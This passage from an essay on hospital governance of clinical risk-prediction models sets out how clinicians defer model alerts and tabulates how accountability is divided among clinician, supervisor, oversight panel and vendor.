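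The reply is convincing for a clinician who has the time and information to judge. A clinician who has neither cannot choose properly, so giving her the choice protects nobody. Hospitals can deal with much of this problem by sending a flag to a central team by default if the clinician does not respond within a set time. Nobody should treat her silence as a decision that the patient is safe. She could then defer monitoring when she has good grounds, without having to do so just to clear her screen.

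The "Not enough time" option on the dismissal list also helps hold managers responsible when clinicians lack time. If 40 clinicians choose it in a month, managers can no longer say they did not know about the shortage. Some managers may want to remove the option for that reason. Hospitals should also refuse contracts in which the vendor disclaims responsibility for the model's faults on the grounds that clinicians can override it.

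### Dividing the duties

The division of accountability below builds on the layers that Madeira and colleagues propose, but splits the hospital's share between a supervisor and an oversight panel. The supervisor is the senior clinician who runs the service. The panel is the multidisciplinary group that the 2018 recommendation called for. No court or regulator has adopted this division.

| Who | Before any deferral | When a clinician defers | After a patient comes to harm |
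|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Learn what the model predicts and where it works badly | Assess the patient, record the reason, arrange follow-up and name a deputy | Care for the patient, explain what happened and leave the original note unchanged |
| Supervisor | Give staff enough time to assess flagged patients | Review repeated renewals and other risky requests, and cover absences | Support the clinician and check whether workload or cover contributed |
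| Oversight panel | Test the model on local patients, and set the threshold, re-trigger and maximum length | Audit deferrals and make sure unanswered flags reach someone | Investigate the whole system and change the rules if they failed |
| Vendor | State the model's purpose, limits and error rates | Keep the scoring and re-triggers working, and warn the hospital before an update | Preserve the logs, disclose known faults and correct them |

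Small hospitals may lack the expertise for their own panel. Madeira and colleagues suggest that they share one with other hospitals in their region, so that individual clinicians are not responsible for technical checks.

After the bus driver's overdose, the panel's most useful task would be to find out how often patients' scores had stopped just short of the re-trigger threshold. If many of those patients had also got worse, the panel should lower the threshold for everyone. The psychiatrist could not have made that change herself or known that it was necessary.
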